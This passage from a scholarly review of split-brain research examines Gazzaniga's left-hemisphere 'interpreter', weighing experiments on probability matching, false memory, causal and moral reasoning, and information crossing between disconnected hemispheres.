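Gazzaniga's position does not require the interpreter to be encapsulated. In Roser and Gazzaniga's account, specialized processes work separately, and the personal narrative appears at a higher level, where their results are combined. This makes the interpreter sound more like a point of integration between modules than a module itself. It answers the objection about chicken sheds, but it also makes the interpreter harder to distinguish from general reasoning, since both can draw on anything the person knows.

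### What each reading predicts

The readings make different predictions about people who lose one ability and keep another. The table also includes a rival view, that explaining is just something people do with language.

| Claim | If language is lost | Can a person lose only the ability to explain? | If the right hemisphere can speak | If nobody asks for a reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language alone | Explaining goes too | No | It explains as well as its language allows | No particular need to explain |
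| Ordinary reasoning | Explaining survives in non-verbal form if reasoning does | No, other reasoning suffers too | It explains as well as it can reason | The person explains if curious |
| Better causal inference on the left | Explaining survives in non-verbal form if causal inference does | No, other causal judgements suffer too | It explains badly and is also poor at other causal problems | Could go either way |
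| A dedicated system | Explaining survives in non-verbal form if the system does | Yes | It talks and reasons but does not explain | The person explains anyway |

Explanation from outside shares the predictions in the last row. It also predicts that if healthy people have no access to the causes of their own actions, they will explain those actions no more accurately than an observer with the same outside evidence.

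The strongest evidence would be a patient who still spoke and reasoned well but could no longer explain things, because a separable system is one that can be lost while others keep working. Finding a patient who could still explain things after losing language would rule out language alone as the source of explanations, but few other possibilities. Testing that patient would require a task without words, such as choosing the picture that shows why something happened.

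When patients develop right-hemisphere speech, it is difficult to know which hemisphere is responsible for what they say, so they offer a less direct test than they seem to. Gazzaniga describes an example in the interview. V.P., who could speak from either hemisphere, saw "break" with her right hemisphere and "fast" with her left. She began to say "break", stopped, changed the vowel and said "breakfast". In Gazzaniga's view, the right hemisphere spoke first, and the left heard it and corrected the pronunciation. If both hemispheres can contribute to a single word, they could also both contribute to a sentence explaining why the patient did something.

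The prediction that the system operates automatically is the hardest to test. J.W.'s admission that he did not know why he had drawn a telephone looks like a counterexample, but a defender could say that his interpreter had run but produced no explanation. If that answer is always available, nothing a patient says can count against the claim. A better test is whether people keep looking for explanations when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

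### Social pressure

A rival explanation is that the patients were just being cooperative. An adult who can't explain what their own hand did may feel foolish or worried, especially in front of a researcher they have known for years, and a plausible reason gets everyone past the awkward moment. This view also fits the history in Gazzaniga's interview, in which the experimenters began to hear made-up reasons when they started asking for reasons.

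Social pressure is a weaker explanation for why the patients seemed to believe what they said. Hirstein's proposal that the disconnected left hemisphere also fails to check its answers would help explain this, because a person who gives an answer out of politeness and never notices a problem with it might well come to believe it.

Roser and Gazzaniga describe a guessing task in which nobody asks for a reason. The patient presses a button to predict where a light will appear. They report that the left hemisphere does worse than the right, and they think this is because it is driven to form hypotheses even when doing so doesn't help. If they are right, the left hemisphere's habit of explaining is not just politeness, and it doesn't depend on speech.

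### Language as the source

In a stronger version of the language view, Goel accepts that the left hemisphere has an interpreter but suggests that it may be a by-product of language. In his account, language uses separate and fairly precise symbols, so putting an idea into words commits the speaker to one possibility and excludes many others. Linguists have also argued that notions such as cause and consequence are built into the structure of language. A person with such a system would draw simple connections almost without effort and would tend to settle questions that should be left open. P.S., for example, used his knowledge of farms to connect a chicken and a shovel.

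This version does not require the patient to say anything. A left hemisphere that represents the world in this way might also look for patterns in flashing lights, so the guessing task doesn't refute this version.

Goel's evidence comes partly from studies of reasoning. Arguments with familiar content, such as "all apples are red fruit; all red fruit are delicious; therefore all apples are delicious", mainly engage the left prefrontal cortex. When letters replace the terms in the same argument, people use frontal areas on both sides. Goel takes this to mean that the left side relies on connections between meanings, and that the right is also needed when there are none.

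He also compares people with pigeons. Pigeons need about 1,600 trials to behave as though they understand that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C. People who learn by the same method need about 800, but when told the relations explicitly, most people understand within one or two trials. This suggests that language makes the inference much easier. However, an explicit statement also tells people what the task is about, which the pigeons and the 800-trial learners had to work out for themselves, so some of the reduction in trials may not come from the structure of language.

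More importantly, an ability can originate in language and later become separable from it. Reading depends on language, yet some people lose the ability to read after a stroke and can still speak and write. The same could be true of explaining. Even if Goel is right about where the interpreter came from, we would still need evidence from brain damage to know whether adults have a dedicated system.

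### Causal inference

The most serious rival may be the claim that the left hemisphere is simply better at causal inference. It accounts for much of what Gazzaniga says about the interpreter, including his remark about relationships between events. It also predicts that the left hemisphere will do better on problems that have nothing to do with the patient's own behaviour. In one such problem that Bower mentions, the left hemisphere can tell that "bleed" goes with "pin" and "finger", but the right usually can't.

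Gazzaniga needs evidence from tasks with buttons, lights and pictures to show that the interpreter is more than speech. But the more kinds of task he includes, the more the interpreter looks like a general ability to find patterns and causes rather than a system for explaining.

A defender of the interpreter could reply that a system can be specialized for a job without being limited to one subject. The visual system handles faces, trees and printed words, but nobody considers it general intelligence. An interpreter might likewise form hypotheses about everything from lights to shovels. This reply is fair, but the defender would then have to show that forming hypotheses is separable from the rest of reasoning.

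One way to test for a dedicated explanation system would be to compare two directions of causal reasoning. The patient in the pin-and-finger example reasons from a cause to its effect, while P.S. in the shovel trial reasoned from an effect, his hand on the card, to a supposed cause. General causal inference should help with both, but a system for explaining should matter mainly for the second. A hemisphere that could predict effects but not suggest causes would be good evidence for a dedicated system. The experimenter would have to make the two tasks equally difficult, because thinking of a cause from scratch is usually harder than recognizing what comes next.

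## Controlled comparisons of the two hemispheres

Since the 1980s, researchers have given both hemispheres of split-brain patients the same problems and compared the answers. The patient usually points or presses a button, so a hemisphere that can't speak can still do well. Most of these experiments involve only one or two patients, often J.W. or V.P., but they test Gazzaniga's claim in a way the shovel trial could not, because either hemisphere could perform better.

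### Guessing where a dot will appear

George Wolford, Michael Miller and Gazzaniga published the best-known of these experiments in 2000. Two split-brain patients had to predict repeatedly which of two things would happen next. Steckler, Hamlin and colleagues (2017) report in *Moral judgement by the disconnected left and right cerebral hemispheres* that a dot flashed in one place on 80 per cent of trials and in another on the other 20 per cent, in random order. The left hemisphere guessed each place about as often as the dot appeared there, a strategy called probability matching. The right hemisphere learned to choose the more common place over and over, which is called maximizing.

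Maximizing is the better strategy. Let p be the probability of the commoner outcome, and q the proportion of trials on which someone guesses it. In a random sequence the guesses can't anticipate the outcomes, so the expected proportion of correct guesses is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p).

Someone who matches guesses the more frequent event at the rate it occurs, p, so their expected score is p² + (1 − p)². Someone who maximizes always guesses that event, so their expected score is p. When p is 0.8, matching scores 68 per cent and maximizing scores 80 per cent. When p is 0.7, the scores are 58 and 70 per cent.

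The usual explanation for matching is that people think there is a pattern. People who believe the rarer outcome follows a rule try to predict when it is due, and end up guessing it about as often as it happens. Gazzaniga's group takes the left hemisphere's matching as a sign that the interpreter is searching for a pattern, even though the search lowers the score.

Matching guesses to the frequency of each outcome scores only slightly lower than always guessing the more frequent one. If the more frequent outcome has probability p, the gap is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is 12 percentage points at both 0.7 and 0.8 and never exceeds 12.5. Over 40 trials, someone who matches gets about five fewer right than someone who maximizes, while luck alone typically moves either score by about three. The left hemisphere may keep searching for a pattern because the loss is hard to notice.

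A person can also match the frequencies without searching for a pattern, by always guessing whatever happened on the previous trial. The more common outcome occurs on a proportion p of trials, so this person guesses it at the same rate and earns the same score. To distinguish this habit from a search for patterns, an experimenter has to look at the order of the guesses as well as their totals.

Most healthy people match their guesses to how often each outcome occurs. In *Brain activations associated with probability matching*, Miller, Valsangkar-Smyth and colleagues (2005) scanned 22 volunteers who each made 400 predictions about a shape that appeared at the top of the screen 70 per cent of the time. Eighteen of them guessed "top" on between 56 and 82 per cent of trials. The other four did so on more than 90 per cent, and one of these told the experimenter he knew it would get him the most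 correct answers. All four had intact left hemispheres, so people can at least give up matching once they realise that another strategy gets more answers right.

The same group had found earlier that people also switch from matching to maximizing when they must do a demanding memory task at the same time. This counts somewhat against the idea of an automatic interpreter, which should keep running when a person's attention is elsewhere. Matching seems to depend on working memory, the limited store people use to keep a phone number in mind, and so do many other kinds of thinking. To that extent, the result favours the weakest of the four readings of the interpreter, that it is just ordinary reasoning.

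The scans did not reveal a left-hemisphere interpreter either. In the 18 people who matched, predicting the shape's position produced more activity than reporting where it had just been, but mostly in the right hemisphere. Ten of them also did a harder comparison task, reporting where the shape had been three trials earlier. Prediction produced no more activity than this task in any of the areas identified by the first comparison, and Miller and colleagues concluded that the right-sided activity had come from working memory.

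They therefore had no activity to attribute to the interpreter. They suggested that it might always be active, or that their scanner might have missed it. If it is always active, no scan that works by comparing one task with another could detect it. A missed signal is a reasonable explanation in a comparison of ten people. They also called the notion of a strictly left-hemisphere interpreter "questionable", even though two of them had run the original experiment with Gazzaniga.

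### The same game with faces

One reason for their doubt was a further experiment with a split-brain patient. Miller and Valsangkar-Smyth (2005), in *Probability matching in the right hemisphere*, had him guess which of two types of face would come next. They chose faces because his right hemisphere was known to process them better than his left. This time the right hemisphere matched its guesses to how often each type appeared, and the left did not.

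A system that exists only in the left hemisphere can't produce this result. The man's left hemisphere may have stopped matching because it had trouble telling the two types of face apart, and so had no sequence to find a pattern in, but that wouldn't explain why his right hemisphere started matching. Either the right hemisphere also has an interpreter, or matching isn't a sign of one and the original experiment wasn't evidence for an interpreter on the left.

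Perhaps each hemisphere looks for patterns in the material it handles well, and otherwise always guesses the more common outcome. This would fit the face results and the finding that people also maximized when a memory task left them with less spare capacity. It does not easily explain the dot results, because the right hemisphere is generally better at judging where things are and so should have looked for patterns in the dots' positions, yet it maximized. The face experiment had one patient and the original had two, so some of the difference in results may also come from differences between people or sessions rather than between dots and faces.

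Whatever explains the reversal, it counts most against the view that the left hemisphere has a dedicated system for generating explanations. It fits best with the view that the interpreter is ordinary reasoning, because that view doesn't require the two hemispheres to differ in kind.

### Remembering things that never appeared

In a 1992 study, Elizabeth Phelps and Gazzaniga looked for signs of the interpreter in memory by showing split-brain patients a set of scenes with a common theme and later testing each hemisphere separately. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reports that the left hemisphere "recognized" scenes it had never seen if they fitted the theme, while the right hemisphere's memory was accurate. If the scenes had shown a picnic, for example, the left hemisphere might have claimed to remember someone unpacking a basket because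 people do that at picnics.

A hemisphere that said "yes" to everything would also recognize scenes that weren't there, so the useful comparison is between new items that fit the theme and new items that don't. Corballis reports that the right hemisphere was no more likely to accept those that fit than those that didn't, both in this study and in one that Janet Metcalfe, Margaret Funnell and Gazzaniga published in 1995. The left hemisphere tended to accept the items that fit. The hemispheres therefore differ in how much they rely on the theme, and a general readiness to say "yes" does not explain the difference.

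In *Hemispheric Encoding Asymmetry is More Apparent Than Real*, Miller, Kingstone and Gazzaniga tested J.W. and V.P. on words and on photographs of unfamiliar faces. They flashed 16 items to each hemisphere and, ten minutes later, tested it on those items and eight new ones. While studying the items, the patients made either a superficial judgement, such as whether a word contained the letter "a", or a deeper one, such as whether it named a living thing. The deeper judgement improved memory for words only in the left hemisphere and memory for faces only in the right, so the right hemisphere does not simply have the more faithful memory.

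The table gives the percentage of new items that each hemisphere wrongly recognized after the deeper judgement.

| Patient | Hemisphere | New words | New faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.W. | Left | 28% | 54% |
| J.W. | Right | 47% | 38% |
| V.P. | Left | 19% | 42% |
| V.P. | Right | 57% | 15% |

In both patients, the right hemisphere wrongly accepted more new words than the left, and the left wrongly accepted more new faces. V.P.'s right hemisphere accepted about 18 of 32 new words, and her left only about six. The words were concrete nouns rather than scenes from a story, so these errors probably reflect poor memory for the material more than an attempt to make sense of it.

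False recognition of items that fit a theme is still the more interesting kind of error, because it involves filling a gap with background knowledge, much as P.S. did with the chicken shed. But a patient can make this error without working out why anything happened. A hemisphere that stores scenes by their meaning will confuse scenes with similar meanings, even if it isn't explaining them. The view that the left hemisphere's habits come from language fits the result at least as well as any of the four readings.

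### From a match and a log to a bonfire

Two other experiments tested causal reasoning directly. In 1984, Gazzaniga and Charlotte Smylie presented two objects to one hemisphere, and the patient pointed with the opposite hand to a picture of the result of combining them. Marinsek and colleagues give the example of a match and a wooden log, with a bonfire, a woodpile and a lit cigarette to choose from. Only the left hemisphere could do the task, whether the objects appeared as pictures or as words.

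The wrong answers include a woodpile, which goes with the log, and a cigarette, which goes with the match, so a hemisphere that considered only one of the objects would often pick one of these. The patients' right hemispheres had good vocabularies, so it's unlikely that they failed because they didn't recognize the objects. Gazzaniga and Smylie studied two such right hemispheres and used the phrase "dissociation of language and cognition" in their paper's title.

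Corballis notes that the right hemisphere often knows the meanings of words but seldom shows much grasp of grammar. Combining "match" and "log" into the thought that one sets fire to the other may rely on the same ability as combining a verb with its object. If so, a right hemisphere with an excellent vocabulary could still fail to make the connection for a reason related to language. Using pictures instead of words doesn't rule this out, because the patient still has to work out how the two things are related.

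This task runs from causes to an effect, whereas P.S. had to find a cause. Matthew Roser and colleagues came closer to P.S.'s problem in a 2005 study that separated two abilities, both called causal reasoning. One is seeing a collision as causal. When one billiard ball strikes another and the second moves off at once, people seem to see the first ball make it move, and a gap or delay weakens the impression. The other ability is inferring a cause from a series of observations. If a light comes on whenever you press one switch and never when you press only the other, you can work out which switch controls it, although you can't see the connection.

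The right hemisphere was better than the left at perceiving causes in collisions. According to Marinsek and colleagues, only the left hemisphere could use evidence to work out an underlying causal structure.

Together these experiments are the best evidence for the second reading, that the left hemisphere is better at causal inference. The left hemisphere did better both at predicting an effect and at working back to a cause. If explaining had a dedicated system, the left hemisphere might have done better at only one of these. The tasks differed in too many other ways to settle the matter, but there is no sign here of a separate ability to explain. The collision results also limit the second reading, because the left hemisphere's advantage seems to cover only causes that people must infer, not those they can see.

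### Other people's reasons

The evidence mostly suggests that the left hemisphere is not good at understanding why other people act, though we might expect it to be if it is the specialist in explaining behaviour.

Ortigue, King and colleagues (2009), in *Right hemisphere dominance for understanding the intentions of others*, tested a 55-year-old woman who is almost certainly V.P., since her age and surviving fibres match. She watched 240 short sequences of still frames in which a hand picked up an object, such as a bottle of water, and then used it properly, by pouring water into a glass, or improperly, by pouring it beside the glass. In half the blocks she judged whether the grasp was correct, which the researchers treated as a question about what the person was doing. In the other half she judged whether the outcome was correct, which they treated as a question about why the person was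 doing it.

| Question | Left hemisphere correct | Right hemisphere correct | Left hemisphere's average time | Right hemisphere's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the grasp correct? | 81% | 73% | 1,522 ms | 1,963 ms |
| Was the outcome correct? | 83% | 86% | 2,500 ms | 1,750 ms |

Her right hemisphere was three-quarters of a second faster on the outcome question, and her left was almost half a second faster on the grasp. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the finding is only about speed.

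The outcome question probably had little to do with reasons. To answer it, the patient had to judge position, such as whether the water was going into the glass or the hammer was hitting the nail. Corballis describes several experiments in which the right hemisphere was better at fine spatial judgements, so her right hemisphere could have produced the same response times just by seeing more quickly where the water was landing. The frames also lasted half a second or a second, long enough for her eyes to move, so both hemispheres probably saw the pictures. Ortigue and colleagues identified the hemisphere by the hand that pressed the key.

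Moral judgement is a better test because it often depends on what somebody believed. Miller, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2010), in *Abnormal moral reasoning in complete and partial callosotomy patients*, read stories to six patients and 22 healthy people and asked whether each action was "permissible" or "forbidden". In one story, Grace believes a powder is sugar when it is poison, and most people excuse her. If she believes it is poison but it is actually sugar, they usually condemn her, although nobody is hurt.

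The patients relied much less than the healthy people on what the characters believed. When belief and outcome conflicted, the healthy people judged by the belief 72 per cent of the time and the patients 31 per cent. The gap was widest for accidents, where the figures were 61 and 11 per cent. J.W. never excused an accident, though he had the highest known IQ of the six patients.

The researchers had expected this from the three patients whose surgeons had cut the whole callosum. They thought that an area near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes works out what people believe, and that this information could no longer reach the speaking left hemisphere. But the other three patients, who had only partial cuts, answered in much the same way, even though scans showed that their fibres from this area were intact.

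This is a serious problem for the explanation. Miller and colleagues suggest that the area might depend on regions further forward, or that the cuts might have extended further than the scans showed. The disconnection may also not be the cause. Bekir and colleagues found no disconnection syndrome in a man who kept only the rear fibres of his callosum, so the hemispheres of a patient with a partial cut may communicate fairly normally. All six patients also had severe epilepsy and brain surgery, while the healthy people had neither. A group with equally severe epilepsy and no surgery would have been a better comparison.

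The experimenters also assumed that the spoken answers came from the left hemisphere. That assumption is doubtful for J.W. and V.P., who had both developed some right-hemisphere speech.

Steckler's group avoided speech by testing J.W. with puppet shows and simple animations designed for babies. In each one, a character tried to do something, such as open a box, and two others helped or got in the way. J.W. then pointed to a picture of the "nicer" of the two, using his left index finger in some blocks and his right in others. In the important shows he could not choose by outcome, because, for example, one character might knock over a shelf on purpose and another by accident, with the same result.

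With his left hand, J.W. chose the better-intentioned character in 20 of 26 shows, which would be very unlikely by chance. With his right hand, he chose that character in 14 of 26. In simpler shows, where one character helped and the other hindered, he scored 8 out of 8 with his left hand and 2 out of 8 with his right.

The left hemisphere also did poorly on the simple shows, which it should have found easy if it judges by outcomes, as the 2010 study concluded. Steckler and colleagues suggest that it didn't take "nicer" as a moral question at all. They may be right, but then its poor score on the harder shows isn't clear evidence that it failed to understand intentions. Both hemispheres had watched every show, so missing information can't explain the right hand's failures, although the left hemisphere may have paid less attention.

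The right hemisphere's success is more informative. It could recognize good and bad intentions without the left hemisphere's help, and intentions are among the things people cite most often when explaining actions. This makes the second reading hard to maintain for every kind of cause. The result is also odd if the left hemisphere has a dedicated system for explaining what people do. Such a system would presumably need to consider what they wanted and believed, yet J.W.'s right hemisphere seems to have done this better than his left.

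A defender of the left-hemisphere interpreter could answer that understanding an intention and constructing an explanation are separate tasks. The right hemisphere might recognize that a puppet meant well, and the left might put this into words and build an explanation around it. But the healthy brain would then need both hemispheres to explain an ordinary action, which concedes part of the claim that the left hemisphere has a dedicated system for generating explanations.

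### An interpreter in the right hemisphere

Corballis has gone further and proposed that the right hemisphere has its own interpreter, which works on what a person sees. Vision requires interpretation because the image on the retina is flat, and infinitely many three-dimensional arrangements of objects could produce the same image. The brain has to infer which arrangement is there, a process Hermann von Helmholtz called unconscious inference.

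Corballis expects the hemispheres to differ mainly in the later stages of vision. In the early stages, each hemisphere handles only the opposite half of the scene, so an advantage for one hemisphere would leave people with worse sight on one side. The later areas cover both halves, so one hemisphere can specialize without making sight worse on one side. His experiments with split-brain patients fit this idea. The hemispheres were equally good at judging whether two images showed the same thing, but the right hemisphere was better at comparing the spatial details of the same images.

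Tests with two illusions suggest that the right hemisphere does something more like interpretation. In the first illusion, most people see a white square lying on top of four black discs, although the picture contains only discs with a wedge cut out of each. Both hemispheres of two patients could see this square. In the second, the square seems to lie behind a surface with four round holes, so its edges are hidden and the viewer has to infer them. The right hemisphere was considerably better than the left at inferring these edges.

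In the other illusion, a line appears all at once but seems to shoot out from one end. If a dot flashes at one end just beforehand, the line seems to grow from the dot, and a split-brain patient saw this with either hemisphere. If there is a dot at each end and the line is the same colour as one of them, the line tends to look as if it grows from the matching dot. The right hemisphere was more susceptible to this version. Corballis thinks a process in the right hemisphere was working out where the motion had probably come from.

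That is close to asking what caused the motion, and it agrees with Roser's finding about collisions. But it is very different from P.S.'s remark about the shed, because the viewer just sees the line move, without choosing between possible origins or giving reasons for preferring one. Such processes also tend to be unaffected by what a person knows. For example, the illusory white square remains visible after someone explains the illusion. In this respect the right-hemisphere interpreter is a better candidate for a module than the left-hemisphere one, which relies on general knowledge, such as facts about chickens.

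Corballis keeps the left-hemisphere interpreter and proposes a counterpart in the right hemisphere. Funnell, who worked with him and Gazzaniga, has also written a chapter about two interpreting hemispheres. But the proposal greatly broadens the meaning of "interpreter". If the word applies to any process that settles an ambiguous input, then both hemispheres have many interpreters, and finding one on the left is little evidence for a system that produces explanations.

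In a review co-written with Gazzaniga, Marinsek and colleagues propose a different division of work, in which the left hemisphere forms hypotheses and the right hemisphere checks them against the evidence and rejects the bad ones. This would explain why P.S. was so untroubled by his answer about the shovel. His left hemisphere could still produce a reason, but it was disconnected from the hemisphere that might have rejected it. Hirstein similarly suggests that the isolated left hemisphere can't judge its own answers, and Marinsek's group adds that the right hemisphere normally does this.

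They apply the same idea to the moral stories, proposing that the left hemisphere hears about a possible danger, quickly judges the action wrong, and fails to revise that judgment when it learns what the character believed. In the experiment, half of the stories gave the belief before the outcome and half after, and the order made no difference. This result doesn't quite refute the proposal, because every story began with background facts that hinted at the danger. Holding back the hint until the end would be a fairer test.

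Their division is also hard to reconcile with the face experiment. If matching comes from forming hypotheses, the right hemisphere formed hypotheses about faces in that experiment and the left didn't. They could say that each hemisphere does both jobs to some degree, and they do describe the division as a matter of tendencies. That is a weaker claim than saying there is a dedicated system, though much easier to defend.

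### What J.W. said without being asked

In these tasks, the patients predicted dots, recognized scenes and judged strangers, but none of the tasks measured how people explain their own actions. In the shovel trial, the experimenters knew why P.S.'s left hand had moved and could compare his answer with the truth. No controlled comparison of the hemispheres has the same structure, so even a perfect result for the left hemisphere would not show whether it relied on the ability P.S. used.

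The moral studies do contain some explanations. In the 2010 experiment, J.W. sometimes defended his verdicts without being asked. In one story, a waitress served sesame seeds to a customer, falsely believing that they would cause a harmful allergic reaction. J.W. called this permissible and, after a few moments, added, "Sesame seeds are tiny little things. They don't hurt nobody." He gave an unprompted justification for five of the 24 stories in that session.

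The famous demonstrations don't include a count like this one, although this one concerns verdicts rather than actions. Miller and colleagues see the remarks as signs of a spontaneous drive to rationalize, and suggest that J.W. sensed his judgements weren't quite right. But he didn't comment on 19 of the 24 stories. We can't tell whether five remarks is a lot without knowing how often the healthy people made them, and many people chat about their answers when someone reads them stories. The remark about sesame seeds might also have been his real reason, since he had judged by the outcome and the seeds did no harm in that story.

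During the puppet shows, the experimenters sometimes asked J.W. to explain a choice he had made with his right hand. He once said that girls with blonde hair can't be trusted, and another time that the box had moved the most. These reasons sound as strange as the chicken shed explanation, but on the researchers' account the left hemisphere was explaining its own choice, not the right hemisphere's. If it invents reasons even then, being cut off from the real cause can't explain all its errors.

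Steckler and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether the reasons were invented. The experiment didn't control J.W.'s reason for picking a character, and someone guessing among puppets may really go by the hair. J.W. had also been able to speak from his right hemisphere for many years by then, so the hemisphere that gave the reason may not have been the one that made the choice.

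## How completely the hemispheres are disconnected

J.W.'s speech is only one reason to doubt that the hemisphere explaining an action was always unaware of its cause. Some information can reach the other hemisphere despite the cut, and a hemisphere may be able to move the arm on its own side. Gazzaniga's inference assumes that P.S.'s left hemisphere knew nothing about the snow scene and had no part in choosing the shovel. If either assumption is wrong, P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed is weaker evidence for the interpreter than it seems.

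### Patients who could answer with either hand

In *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. The patients noticed stimuli anywhere in view and did well above chance at reporting a stimulus's location, orientation and identity, with either hand or aloud. This held on trials where they felt confident, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation. The results contradict the textbook account, in which a split-brain patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or aloud. But the patients still couldn't compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves a single conscious perceiver.

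Volz, Hillyard and two colleagues, including Gazzaniga, disagreed in *Unifying control over the body* (2018). They describe Pinto's results differently, saying that on crossed trials the patient could report where a stimulus was but not what it was. The two descriptions may refer to different experiments in the study. The difference matters a great deal for the interpreter, because P.S. could not have learned about the snow just from knowing that something had appeared on the left.

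Most of the debate since then has been about consciousness, but the case for an interpreter depends on what information reached the part of the brain that spoke. The number of conscious minds in a patient's head doesn't settle that, because a single mind might not know why the hand moved, and two minds could give each other hints.

In a 2020 joint review, de Haan, Pinto, Volz, Hillyard and several other participants in the dispute agreed that most patients can't compare shapes or objects across the midline. But patients can judge whether two sloping lines, one on each side, would join if extended, and whether two dots flashed in succession look like one moving dot.

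The reviewers disagree about how the patients do these things, and accept that the evidence doesn't show whether a patient has one conscious mind or two. To test this, they suggest asking a patient to pick one of four options and signal the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. Two independent minds would be unlikely to keep making the same choice. Schechter and Bayne (2021), in *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, suggest that a split-brain patient's consciousness may be partially unified. If so, there may be no whole number of minds to count.

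### Three ways round the cut

The first proposed route is through the pathways below the cortex, which the surgeons leave intact. Michael and Paul Corballis and two colleagues favoured this explanation in their 2018 reply to Pinto. There is some direct evidence for it. For example, a painful stimulus to one hand of callosotomy patients produced a response in a touch area in both hemispheres. Gazzaniga had also accepted some unity long before the dispute, writing in *Perceptual and Attentional Processes Following Callosal Section in Humans* (1987) that the two hemispheres share virtually no perceptual information but that attention remains largely integrated.

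Another possibility is that no information crosses between the hemispheres, and the hemisphere that saw the stimulus moves the arm on its own side. This can be mistaken for a transfer of ideas, as with the bow and arrow that Kingstone and Gazzaniga reported in 1995, which J.W. drew with his left hand and whose parts were combined only on the paper. When they showed him "hot" and "dog", the same hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, so the left hemisphere had apparently used the left hand to draw the dog.

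This possibility makes the shovel trial harder to interpret, because pointing at a card is a whole-arm movement, which both hemispheres might control. P.S.'s left hemisphere had seen a chicken claw. If it also moved his left arm, it could have picked the shovel because people use shovels to clean out chicken sheds, and his explanation would have been true. The main evidence against this is that the shovel was the right match for the snow scene. But if he had four cards to choose from, he would have picked the right one by luck a quarter of the time. A long run of correct left-hand choices would make luck very unlikely, so a count of the trials would help here too. De Haan and colleagues also note that nobody has shown that a hemisphere can purposefully control the hand on its own side without help.

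The third proposal is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere informs the other through outward signs, such as small movements of the eyes or face. The patient known as "Joe" did this openly in an experiment by MacKay and MacKay. They flashed a digit in his left visual field, he guessed aloud, and he pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower.

L.B. developed a less visible method. In 1971 Gazzaniga and Hillyard flashed the numbers from 2 to 9 on his left, and he named them accurately but took steadily longer as the numbers got larger. He explained that he counted silently until one "stood out". Volz and colleagues say it is unclear whether the signal that stopped the count came from a slight muscle movement or travelled inside the brain, so even this might be a case of the first route.

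Pinto's group objected that cross-cueing should take time, whereas their patients pointed to a stimulus about as fast on crossed trials as on uncrossed ones. Volz and colleagues replied that the patients had had many years to practise, and that control of the arm on the same side could explain the pointing. That control can't explain the spoken answers, for which Pinto's group didn't report response times. The confidence ratings don't rule out cross-cueing either, because someone who has picked up a reliable cue should also feel confident.

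A patient can appear to compare two stimuli when no information has crossed between the hemispheres. *The disconnection syndrome* (Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga, 1994) discusses a task in which each hemisphere sees a different digit from 1 to 9 and the patient picks the larger. A hemisphere that sees a 1 knows the other digit is larger, and one that sees a 2 will be right seven times out of eight if it guesses that the other is larger. Only a 5 gives no help. Averaged over all pairs, this strategy is right 56 times out of 72, or 78 per cent. J.W. scored 73 per cent with his right hand and 78 per cent with his left. When the experimenters made the strategy useless, his scores fell to 49 and 56 per cent, which were not significantly better than chance.

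### What L.B. and N.G. knew about pictures they could not name

The best evidence about which kinds of information cross between the hemispheres comes from *Cognitive Transfer from Right to Left Hemisphere* (Myers, 1984), a doctoral thesis that Sperry supervised. A brief flash gives a patient little time to take in a picture, so Myers used a method that allowed longer viewing. The patient bit on a fixed bar to keep the head still and looked as far left as possible. A picture placed beyond that limit stayed in the left visual field for several seconds, even if the patient tried to look directly at it.

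L.B. named digits and letters shown this way without a mistake, though he had not been told which ones to expect. When Myers showed him eight drawings of common objects three times each, he named none of them. After Myers showed him the drawings openly and told him their names, he got all 24 right. L.B. seems to have gone through a list of candidates until one felt right, which would explain why he could name the drawings only after learning what the possible answers were.

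N.G., another early California patient, did worse. When she knew the possible digits in advance, she named 100 per cent correctly if there were two, 62 per cent if there were three and 29 per cent if there were eight. Sometimes she consistently swapped the names of two letters, calling "S" by the other letter's name and vice versa. She could evidently tell the two letters apart without knowing which was which.

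These answers might have come from a right hemisphere that had learned to speak, so Myers asked the patients for a word that rhymed with each digit instead. In earlier tests their right hemispheres had failed even to recognize rhymes. L.B. gave a suitable rhyme on 22 of 24 trials, which suggests that his left hemisphere was answering and had somehow learned the digit.

Richer pictures produced stranger results. N.G.'s right hemisphere saw an onion and two lemons, and she pointed to the lemons to show she preferred them. She then let go of the bar and exclaimed, "I taste garlic! Did you put garlic on this thing?" She didn't know where the taste came from and attributed it to the equipment. When she later saw the picture normally, she mistook the onion for garlic.

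Myers concluded that moods, evaluations, associations and the general context of a picture can cross, but not its name or precise identity. This contradicts Gazzaniga and LeDoux's 1978 claim that the left hemisphere learns what the right is doing only by watching the person's actions. Some of the evidence is open to challenge, because Myers got many of the descriptions by asking questions, as in a guessing game, and at least some of the questions contained hints. N.G.'s remark about garlic is harder to explain by hints, because it was a sudden exclamation.

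Seymour and colleagues objected that most of the evidence for sharing between the hemispheres came from just these two patients. They asked J.W. to judge whether two digits were the same. When both digits went to one hemisphere, he was right on 87 to 99 per cent of trials, depending on the hemisphere and hand. When each hemisphere got one digit, he was right 48 per cent of the time with his right hand and 54 per cent with his left, which is no better than guessing. V.P. also failed to compare digits between hemispheres.

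The results are compatible, since recognizing a familiar digit from a vague hint is different from comparing two digits exactly. Seymour and colleagues also accept earlier reports that emotional tone and crude information about shape can cross between the hemispheres. Both sides of the dispute therefore accept that some vague information gets across.

### Surviving fibres

Surgeons can also leave part of the callosum uncut. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, scanned a new group of adult patients and measured how closely activity in one hemisphere rose and fell with activity in the other. Complete cuts caused widespread disruption of this coordination. Patients with some surviving fibres kept much of it, even when only a centimetre of the splenium, the rear end of the callosum, remained.

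Bekir and colleagues ran behavioural tests on one such patient, B.T., and three patients with complete cuts. The table gives their scores on crossed trials.

| Patient | Callosum | Months since surgery | Fingers counted on the left | Touch on one hand located on the other | Objects named from the left hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B.T. | About 1 cm left at the rear | 70 to 87 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
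| N.R. | Cut completely | 6 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| T.J. | Cut completely | 34 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
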